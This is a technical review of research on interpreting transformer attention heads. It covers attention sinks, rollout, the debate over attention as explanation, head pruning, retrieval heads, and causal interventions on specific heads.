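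Researchers also disagree about whether sinks merely switch heads off. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarises the view that they do, and that switching heads off stops information from different tokens from mixing too much in deep models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) argues that sinks also bias some heads towards short-range relations. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that, in models that process images and text, the sink carries global information that influences the output.

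A sink that adds little to a head's output can still be important. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), many heads that specialise in attending to the sink are of limited use, yet removing the start token can substantially harm a model trained with it. One likely reason is that the softmax then moves the weight to tokens with longer value vectors. Diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all positions over several steps, are less sensitive to losing their sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which these models' sinks moved between steps and masking the strongest ones caused only minor losses.

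### Models without sinks

Sun and colleagues found that attention sinks can be suppressed without harming language modelling. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof, which covers one task and softmax attention without additions such as gates.

A gate gives a head another way to contribute nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. The average share of attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models predicted text slightly better. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on sinks in models with about one million parameters, so the effect may depend on model size. They report that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the rest.

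Other designs change the softmax itself. *Softpick* (2025) replaces it with a function that can give every token a weight of zero. With ordinary softmax, 35% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. Adding 1 to the softmax's denominator reduced that share to 16%, gating reduced it to 2%, and Softpick's function reduced it to zero.

Gating doesn't make attention weights easier to interpret, because the gate acts after the weighted sum and so isn't part of the attention matrix. A head might put a weight of 0.9 on a verb while the gate multiplies the head's output by 0.01. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the sink would at least indicate that the head was nearly inactive. Anyone who probes a gated model should therefore record the gate values along with the weights.

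### Positions that hold several words

After the first layer, the vector at the position of "mice" also contains information from other tokens, so attention to that position may bring in information about "chase" or "grey". Most of the heads that agree best with MPRank are in the first layer, so this problem does not affect them, but it does affect BERT's best syntactic heads, many of which are in layers 4 to 9.

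Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. To account for the residual connection, they average each layer's attention matrix *W* with the identity matrix *I*. They then multiply the results for all layers:

$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A_l=A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}$$

Suppose that in layer 1, "good" gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the classification token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the classification token attends only to "good". Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, so the layer-1 row for "good" becomes 0.4 on "not" and 0.6 on "good". The classification token then gets shares of 0.2 from "not", 0.3 from "good" and 0.5 from itself. From the layer-2 weights alone, "not" would seem to have played no part.

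They also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each input token. They trained a small transformer without a causal mask to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and tested both methods on it. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word symbol and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between importance and the classification token's attention.

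| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights were informative in the first layer and nearly useless in the next three, as we would expect if mixing is the problem. The results were much worse for a pretrained model, a small version of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In its last layer, the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

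This is not very surprising, since rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks and assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of the result. Abnar and Zuidema also averaged all the heads in each layer, so their results provide little information about individual heads. They warn that in a decoder both methods would favour early tokens because of the causal mask and would need a correction. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises their evaluation for comparing the methods only with raw attention and lacking a model-independent benchmark of importance. It proposes combining attention with gradients and relevance scores instead.

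### Different weights, same output

Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The third token can therefore appear to be the only source of this output or to contribute nothing to it, depending on which weights the head uses.

In a long enough text, some changes to a head's attention weights will not affect its output. A value vector in BERT-base has 64 numbers, so a change to a row of weights must satisfy 64 equations to leave the output the same, plus one more to keep the sum of the weights at 1. With 128 tokens, there are 128 weights in the row and only 65 equations, which leaves at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output. A head's weights might therefore match a parse tree partly through differences that don't affect its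 output. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called the remainder effective attention. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the usefulness of this correction depends on the length of the text.

A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce many of the alternative rows of weights that would give the same output. The same objection became central to a wider debate about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

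### The debate on attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. These networks process the text in both directions, give each word a weight and pass the weighted sum of the words' hidden states to a classifier. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

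Neither held consistently. On IMDb film reviews, the attention weights had a Kendall's tau of 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of leaving out each word. Replacing the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to about 0.65. The recurrent network's mixing of information between words therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement.

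"Attention is not Explanation" reports that shuffling the attention weights of trained models often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had a large weight. The paper also describes a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights singled out "waste" and the alternative weights singled out "was", but the prediction stayed the same. When models detected diabetes in medical records, however, changing the weights did alter positive predictions, probably because a few words are decisive.

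Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer of trained text classifiers by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest. In their recurrent models that weight whole sentences, the predicted class stayed the same in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the collection, whether they removed the highest-weighted sentence or a random one. They also removed items until the class changed, once in order of attention weight and once in order of gradient. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

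Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. Such a search shows that other weights could give the same prediction, but not that a trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to similar recurrent classifiers.

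"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested models with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On two collections of news texts, this lowered F1 by less than one point. Attention hardly mattered for those tasks, so they can't show whether a high weight means that information is used. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 77.5% to 70.6%. The paper then retrained the models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights were stable for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that "Attention is not Explanation" found for those patients less remarkable.

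For the third test, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without context. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. For the fourth, they trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while producing very different weights. They succeeded, although the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then also tried the adversary's weights in the simpler network. The table gives the simpler network's F1 in per cent.

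| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Original recurrent model | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Adversarial model | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The original weights beat those that the simpler network learned by itself, so they carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights did much worse, except on the anaemia records. But the adversary still predicted about as well as the original model, which supports Jain and Wallace's main point that accurate predictions don't require one particular set of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this as a warning to anyone looking for the one true explanation, but they reply that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

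Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the use of attention to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction, since saliency methods address that goal directly. Some of these methods multiply the gradient for each input word by the word's vector, and others remove a word and measure the change in the output. They usually cover the whole calculation from input to prediction, whereas attention weights describe one step of it. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have problems. Removing a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, some methods give unreliable results, and a list of word scores can't fully explain a complex model. Despite these problems, their argument for preferring saliency methods is hard to rebut when the goal is to explain single predictions.

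### How much carries over to transformers?

Most of these experiments used models with a single attention layer that feeds directly into the prediction. BERT has 144 heads, and the residual stream carries information past all of them, so changing one head's weights may affect the prediction even less than in a recurrent classifier. But attention as a whole matters more for some tasks than for text classification. Bastings and Filippova cite experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal weights badly damaged a translation model, while random weights barely affected text classification.

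The problem of mixing carries over most clearly to transformers, which mix information between tokens in every layer. In Abnar and Zuidema's results, as in the recurrent models, attention weights are useful before mixing and much less useful after it. The exact correlations and the number of removals needed are specific to the classifiers tested.

### One prediction or a stable pattern

Researchers usually probe attention heads to find patterns in the weights, while this debate is about whether the weights explain a model's predictions. Clark and colleagues found that head 8-10 in BERT usually links direct objects to their verbs. They did not claim that this explains why BERT predicted a particular word, and their finding holds even if other weights would have led to the same prediction in every sentence.

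Whether a head follows a syntactic pattern and whether it affects a prediction are separate questions, though some authors treat them as one. A head can reliably link objects to verbs and still have no effect on a given prediction, and it can be decisive for a prediction without following any pattern that a linguist would recognise. Findings of syntactic structure in transformer attention therefore don't contradict Jain and Wallace, although *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study of attention, describes them as doing so.

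A pattern also has to hold across different kinds of text to describe a head in general. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Guo and colleagues in which a head in Llama 2 7B attends to various tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text. A study that used only Wikipedia would classify this head as inactive. In another example, a head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, so its average attention would mostly reflect when it does nothing. Scoring heads on several kinds of text, and reporting how much of their attention goes to the sink in each, would reveal both cases.

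## Do the heads found this way affect what the model does?

Researchers test whether a head with a stable pattern affects what the model writes by changing the head and checking whether the model's output changes. The invented head for "Cats chase grey mice" can illustrate the main ways to do this. Without its causal mask, the head gives "mice" 0.40 of the attention from "chase", and its output for "chase" is (1.35, 0.20).

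| Intervention | What the researcher changes | Output for "chase" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | (1.35, 0.20) |
| Ablation | Sets the head's output to zero | (0, 0) |
| Editing the weights upwards | Sets the weight on "mice" to 0.99 | (1.99, 0.00) |
| Editing the weights downwards | Sets the weight on "mice" to 0.01 | (0.92, 0.33) |
| Patching | Inserts the head's output for the verb of another sentence | for example (0.30, 0.90) |

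In the two edited rows, the other words share the remaining weight in the same proportions as before. Pruning removes many heads at once, often with further training so the rest of the network can adapt.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on the head's output. Editing the weights is a closer test of a probing result, because it keeps the head and changes only where it attends. Patching tests whether a difference between two inputs passes through the head. *Separating Syntax from Language* used patching to find heads that affect sentence structure.

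### Pruning translation models

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate from English into Russian, German or French. Each encoder has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. They first estimated each head's contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network, dividing the predicted word's score among the parts that produced it. In every layer, a few heads contributed far more than the rest.

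Judging by their attention matrices, these heads appear to have three roles. Positional heads attend to a neighbouring token. Syntactic heads find a word's subject, object, adjective or adverb at least 10% more often than always choosing the most common position would. In a model trained on film subtitles, for example, the best head for linking objects to their verbs was right 84% of the time, against 46% for position alone. The third role, attending to rare words, belongs to a single head in the first layer. In subtitle sentences with a word outside the 500 most common, this head attended most to the rarest word 66% of the time. It was by far the most relevant head in its layer in every model.

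To see which heads the encoder could do without, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate *g<sub>i</sub>* and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i P(g_i\neq 0)$$

A larger λ closes more gates. The gates ended up almost fully open or fully closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed. The decoder stayed fixed, so it could not learn to perform the removed heads' functions.

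On subtitles, cutting the encoder from 48 heads to four lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 0.25 points from about 32. On the harder WMT collection, the score with ten heads was within 0.15 points of the full model's. Heads with one of the three roles tended to be removed last, and all three roles were still present when 17 heads remained.

This is good evidence that the roles are useful for translation, but weaker evidence that the original model depended on those particular heads, because the encoder kept learning during pruning. Voita and colleagues saw some functions "drift" to other heads, with positional heads starting to track grammar as well. A surviving head may therefore have acquired its role during pruning.

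Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English-French translation model without retraining it. When they removed each of the 96 encoder heads in turn, BLEU changed significantly for only eight (p < 0.01), and it improved for four of those. About one significant result would be expected by chance in 96 tests. The largest loss from removing a single head was 0.53 points, from a starting score of 36.05.

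Michel and colleagues also found that most layers worked with just one head. In a BERT fine-tuned for logical inference, cutting any single layer from 12 heads to its best one did not significantly reduce accuracy. But the translation model lost 13.56 points when they did the same to its last cross-attention layer. This is not surprising, since the decoder depends on cross-attention for information about the source sentence.

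Removing heads throughout the network was more harmful. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly the model's error responded to a small change in each head's output, and removed the lowest-ranked first. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. Voita and colleagues, who retrained their model, removed over 90% of its encoder heads on subtitle translation. The models and the sets of heads differ, but retraining probably accounts for much of the gap, because a network can learn to manage with few heads even if it currently uses many.

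The single-head results are a bigger problem for probing, because if removing almost any head makes no measurable difference, removing one that matches a parse tree probably won't either, at least on a broad measure such as BLEU. One possible reason is that several heads do the same job. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces this redundancy in a simplified model that needs only about one head per hidden feature of the data. Averaging over thousands of sentences can also hide subtle effects, so a narrower test is often more informative.

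### Retrieval heads

In the best-known test of this kind, a model must find one sentence, the "needle", in a long and unrelated text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy the needle into the answer. A head gets credit for a token if, while the model writes that token, the head attends most to the same token inside the needle. If the needle has ten tokens and the head gets credit for nine, its retrieval score is 0.9. In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1.

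The researchers then masked these heads and tested the models on needles they hadn't used to select them. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score to below 50. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With its retrieval heads masked, a model gave a fluent answer that recommended the beach instead.

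The effect was also larger on tasks where the model had to refer back to earlier text. In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles that the model had to read. Masking barely affected questions that the model answered directly from memory, but it harmed answers with written reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

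Retrieval heads are probably the clearest case of heads selected partly by their attention that also affect what the model does. However, the retrieval score also requires the attended token to match the token the model writes, so it is tied to behaviour before any intervention. The comparison with random heads is also fairly lenient, because roughly half or more of the heads in each model never retrieve anything. A stricter control would use heads from the same layers that attend just as sharply to other tokens.

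In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used retrieval heads to improve newer models. They had a model answer ordinary chat requests twice, once intact and once with some heads masked, and then trained it to prefer the answers it gave when intact. If retrieval heads matter for long texts, masking them should give the most useful training signal. The table shows scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

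| Heads masked for the worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Random heads, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

For Llama, masking retrieval heads gave a gain of 2.28 points, but masking non-retrieval heads gave about a third of that gain. For Qwen, the choice of heads made almost no difference at this length, and at shorter lengths masking retrieval heads scored 0 to 1.7 points above the control in the third row. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen's retrieval being spread over more heads. That is plausible, and it would limit what we can learn from a list of top-scoring heads in such a model.

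### Pronouns in translation

To translate "it" into German, a model has to choose between "er", "sie" and "es", depending on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, measured three things for every head in two translation models:

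- how much attention it gives to the relevant word
- whether it gives more when the model picks the right pronoun
- how accuracy changes when they set that attention to 0.01 or 0.99

The models had to rank translations that differed only in the pronoun. The smaller model, OpusMT, chose correctly in 78% to 79% of cases when its input included earlier sentences.

Six of OpusMT's cross-attention heads stood out for attending from the German pronoun to the English one. When Mąka and colleagues changed the weights of these heads, only two affected accuracy, one of them slightly. In the larger model, NLLB-200, several encoder heads linked English pronouns to their nouns during translation into French, but changing their weights did not affect accuracy. Researchers who looked only at attention would have reported all of these as pronoun heads.

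The most influential head was in OpusMT's decoder. Its attention to the noun had a correlation of over 0.3 with correct answers. Lowering that attention to 0.01 reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it to 0.99 increased accuracy by more than 5. Correlation only partly predicted the effects of other heads, since some with low correlations had large effects.

Other heads didn't normally attend to the noun, but forcing them to do so improved accuracy by up to 3 points in NLLB-200. These heads can evidently pass on useful information about gender, although they don't usually do so. A loss of accuracy from lowering a head's attention weight is therefore better evidence of what the head already contributes than a gain from raising it. Mąka and colleagues also trained selected OpusMT heads to attend more to the right word, which raised accuracy by up to 5 points without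 reducing translation quality.

The heads that didn't respond may still have a role. Another head may supply the same information, or they may help with something other than choosing pronouns. Mąka and colleagues interpret them in the second way.

### Suppressing grammar during training

All of these experiments alter a model that has already been trained, though some then train it further. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead intervened while BERT-base was being trained. They parsed its training text and added a term to the training objective that penalised attention between grammatically related words, or rewarded it when the term's sign was reversed.

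In ordinary training, the match between heads and parse trees rose abruptly after roughly 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The model's grammatical judgements improved soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues measured these judgements with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, so guessing scores 0.50. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, including scores on GLUE, a collection of general language tasks.

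| Attention between related words | Prediction error (lower is better) | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 supports a causal role, but "necessary" seems too strong given the overall scores. A model that could hardly use such attention still did much better than chance. Chen and colleagues also accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar.

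The penalty may also deprive the model of information other than grammar, because it stops the model from attending to a verb's subject and object, which are often the most informative words for predicting the verb. The worse prediction error and GLUE score fit this explanation. A comparison model with a penalty on attention between equally many unrelated word pairs at similar distances would help separate the two effects.

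The second row shows that rewarding syntactic attention made the model worse overall and didn't improve its grammar, so a closer match with parse trees in a probe isn't a sign of a better model. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between that match and the model's abilities across ordinary training runs with different random starting points.

### Why removing a head can mislead

Ablation can miss a head that matters because other heads compensate for its loss. For example, when Wu, Wang and colleagues masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the weaker ones still retrieved part of the needle, so the model mentioned the sandwich but not the park. Removing heads in groups reduces this problem, but there are too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers need some prior idea of which heads belong together.

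A head isn't necessarily useful just because the model fails without it. Suppose an early head always adds 5 to one entry of the residual stream and a later head always subtracts 5, so their effects cancel. If a researcher removes only the early head, the later one still subtracts 5, and the next layers receive a value that never occurred in training. Performance may collapse, even though the model would do equally well with both heads removed.

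Chen and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which a head becomes useful early in training but later loses its function, like the human tailbone. The rest of the network would have developed to rely on the head's presence and couldn't easily adjust to its absence. This possibility was one of their reasons for intervening during training.

Replacing a head's output with its average over many texts, or with its output on another real input, keeps the values closer to normal than setting them to zero, but the combination of the patched head and the rest of the network may still be unusual. These tests also don't show what a head does in other contexts. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work by Nam and colleagues on heads that help or interfere depending on the context. This dependence may explain why removing some heads improved Michel and colleagues'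 translations.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

Some researchers study the learned matrices directly, so their description of a head doesn't depend on a choice of texts. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, ask what a head would write if it attended entirely to one token. They multiply the vectors of all input tokens, *E*, by the head's value and output matrices, combined as *W<sub>VO</sub>*, and then by the matrix *U* that turns vectors into scores for output tokens:

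$$M=E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

The row of *M* for "France" shows which tokens the head promotes when it attends to "France". If "Paris" is near the top, and the same holds for at least 15% of the pairs in a list of countries and capitals, the head is classified as mapping countries to capitals.

They compared these scores with the heads' outputs on short prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.85 for capitals but only 0.36 for a word's last letter once the head could attend to the whole prompt. They then removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 at once in Pythia-12B. The table shows this model's accuracy on the task itself and on control tasks that use other relations.

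| Relation | Intact model | Without its heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, without its heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The control tasks are a strength of this design. They show that the heads for capitals are fairly specific to that task, while those for comparatives also matter for other tasks. But because so many heads are removed at once, the results show little about any single head.

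Elhelo and Geva's method describes what a head writes about a token, which attention probing leaves out. They used it to find 25 heads in GPT-2 small that copy or suppress names, or perform similar operations, and that earlier analyses hadn't recognised. The method doesn't show where a head attends, so it can't establish whether such a head ever attends to a name.

Yamagiwa and colleagues instead compare the weights of two heads. Each weight matrix of a GPT-2 small head reads from or writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Their projection kernel measures how much two of these subspaces overlap, from 0 (none) to 64 (complete). Two random subspaces would have an average overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3. A large overlap between the output of an early head and the queries of a later one suggests that the early head influences where the later one attends.

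Yamagiwa and colleagues checked the measure against 36 heads with known roles in a task about names. In GPT-2, ranking pairs of heads by overlap picked out these heads with an average precision of about 0.40, compared with 0.27 for an older measure and roughly 0.25 for a random order. In two other small models, the overlap ranking scored 0.25 to 0.27. The measure therefore agrees with known behaviour in GPT-2, but only modestly, and they acknowledge that it doesn't directly identify what a head does.

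Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested a link between attention heads by changing the model. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that "inhibition" heads make a later "mover" head attend less to "John". Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's weights into 64 components and found that one or two matched the mover head's weights far better than the others. Deleting the best-matching component usually lowered the mover head's preference for "Mary" by 7% to 14%.

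They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along that component's direction. The vector's size and sign determined which of the two names the mover head avoided, regardless of which was correct. Random heads and other components had no such effect. This experiment identifies a cause of part of an attention pattern, which comparing the pattern with an outside signal can't do.

### Summaries and central phrases

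For phrase centrality, the closest causal evidence comes from summarisation. In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) kept all the heads of a fine-tuned BART but stopped selected cross-attention heads from attending to unimportant words. They used a separate network, trained on human summaries, to identify the important words.

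Restricting attention heads to words marked as important raised ROUGE-1 from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 53.00 to 53.52 on New York Times articles. It made almost no difference on XSum (45.36 and 45.35), whose summaries copy less from the article. In a preliminary test that used the human summaries to mark the important words, the largest gain came from restricting 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer. The combined effect of several heads differed from the sum of their separate effects.

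Changing where cross-attention goes changes what BART includes in a summary, which supports the idea that attention influences the selection of content. But the gain exists only because the heads don't already attend exclusively to the important words, so the result doesn't support the idea that particular heads identify what is central.

In *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) started from the heads that mattered most to a BERT summariser. Many of these attended to other occurrences of the same token, to tokens in the same sentence, or to a neighbouring token. They then built these patterns into some heads of small, newly trained summarisers. Using all the patterns together raised ROUGE-1 from 40.50 to 41.42. The same-token pattern alone added 0.03 points and the same-sentence pattern 0.05,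 but the two together added 0.84.

Li and colleagues suggest that this combination lets the model favour sentences whose words occur often in the document. Word frequency is a crude measure of importance, and repetition also raises a phrase's MPRank score. The experiment shows that a summariser can use such a pattern, but it doesn't show that the heads Wu, Ahmad and Chang found in GPT-2, BART and T5 are used this way.

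None of the interventions described here targets heads chosen for their agreement with MPRank, so they don't test whether these "centrality" heads affect what the model does. A researcher could test this by training BART-base to generate keyphrases, making head 0-6 of its decoder spread its attention evenly, and checking whether the model proposes phrases that are less central. As controls, the researcher could make the same change to other first-layer heads and measure how changing head 0-6 affects a task that doesn't depend on important phrases, since damage in the first layer can affect everything after it.

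Even if removing a head clearly lowered keyphrase quality, the drop would not show why. Voita and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends to rare words and matters for translation. A head like that would often pick out technical terms, so removing it might well harm keyphrase generation even if the head had no information about how central those terms are to the document.
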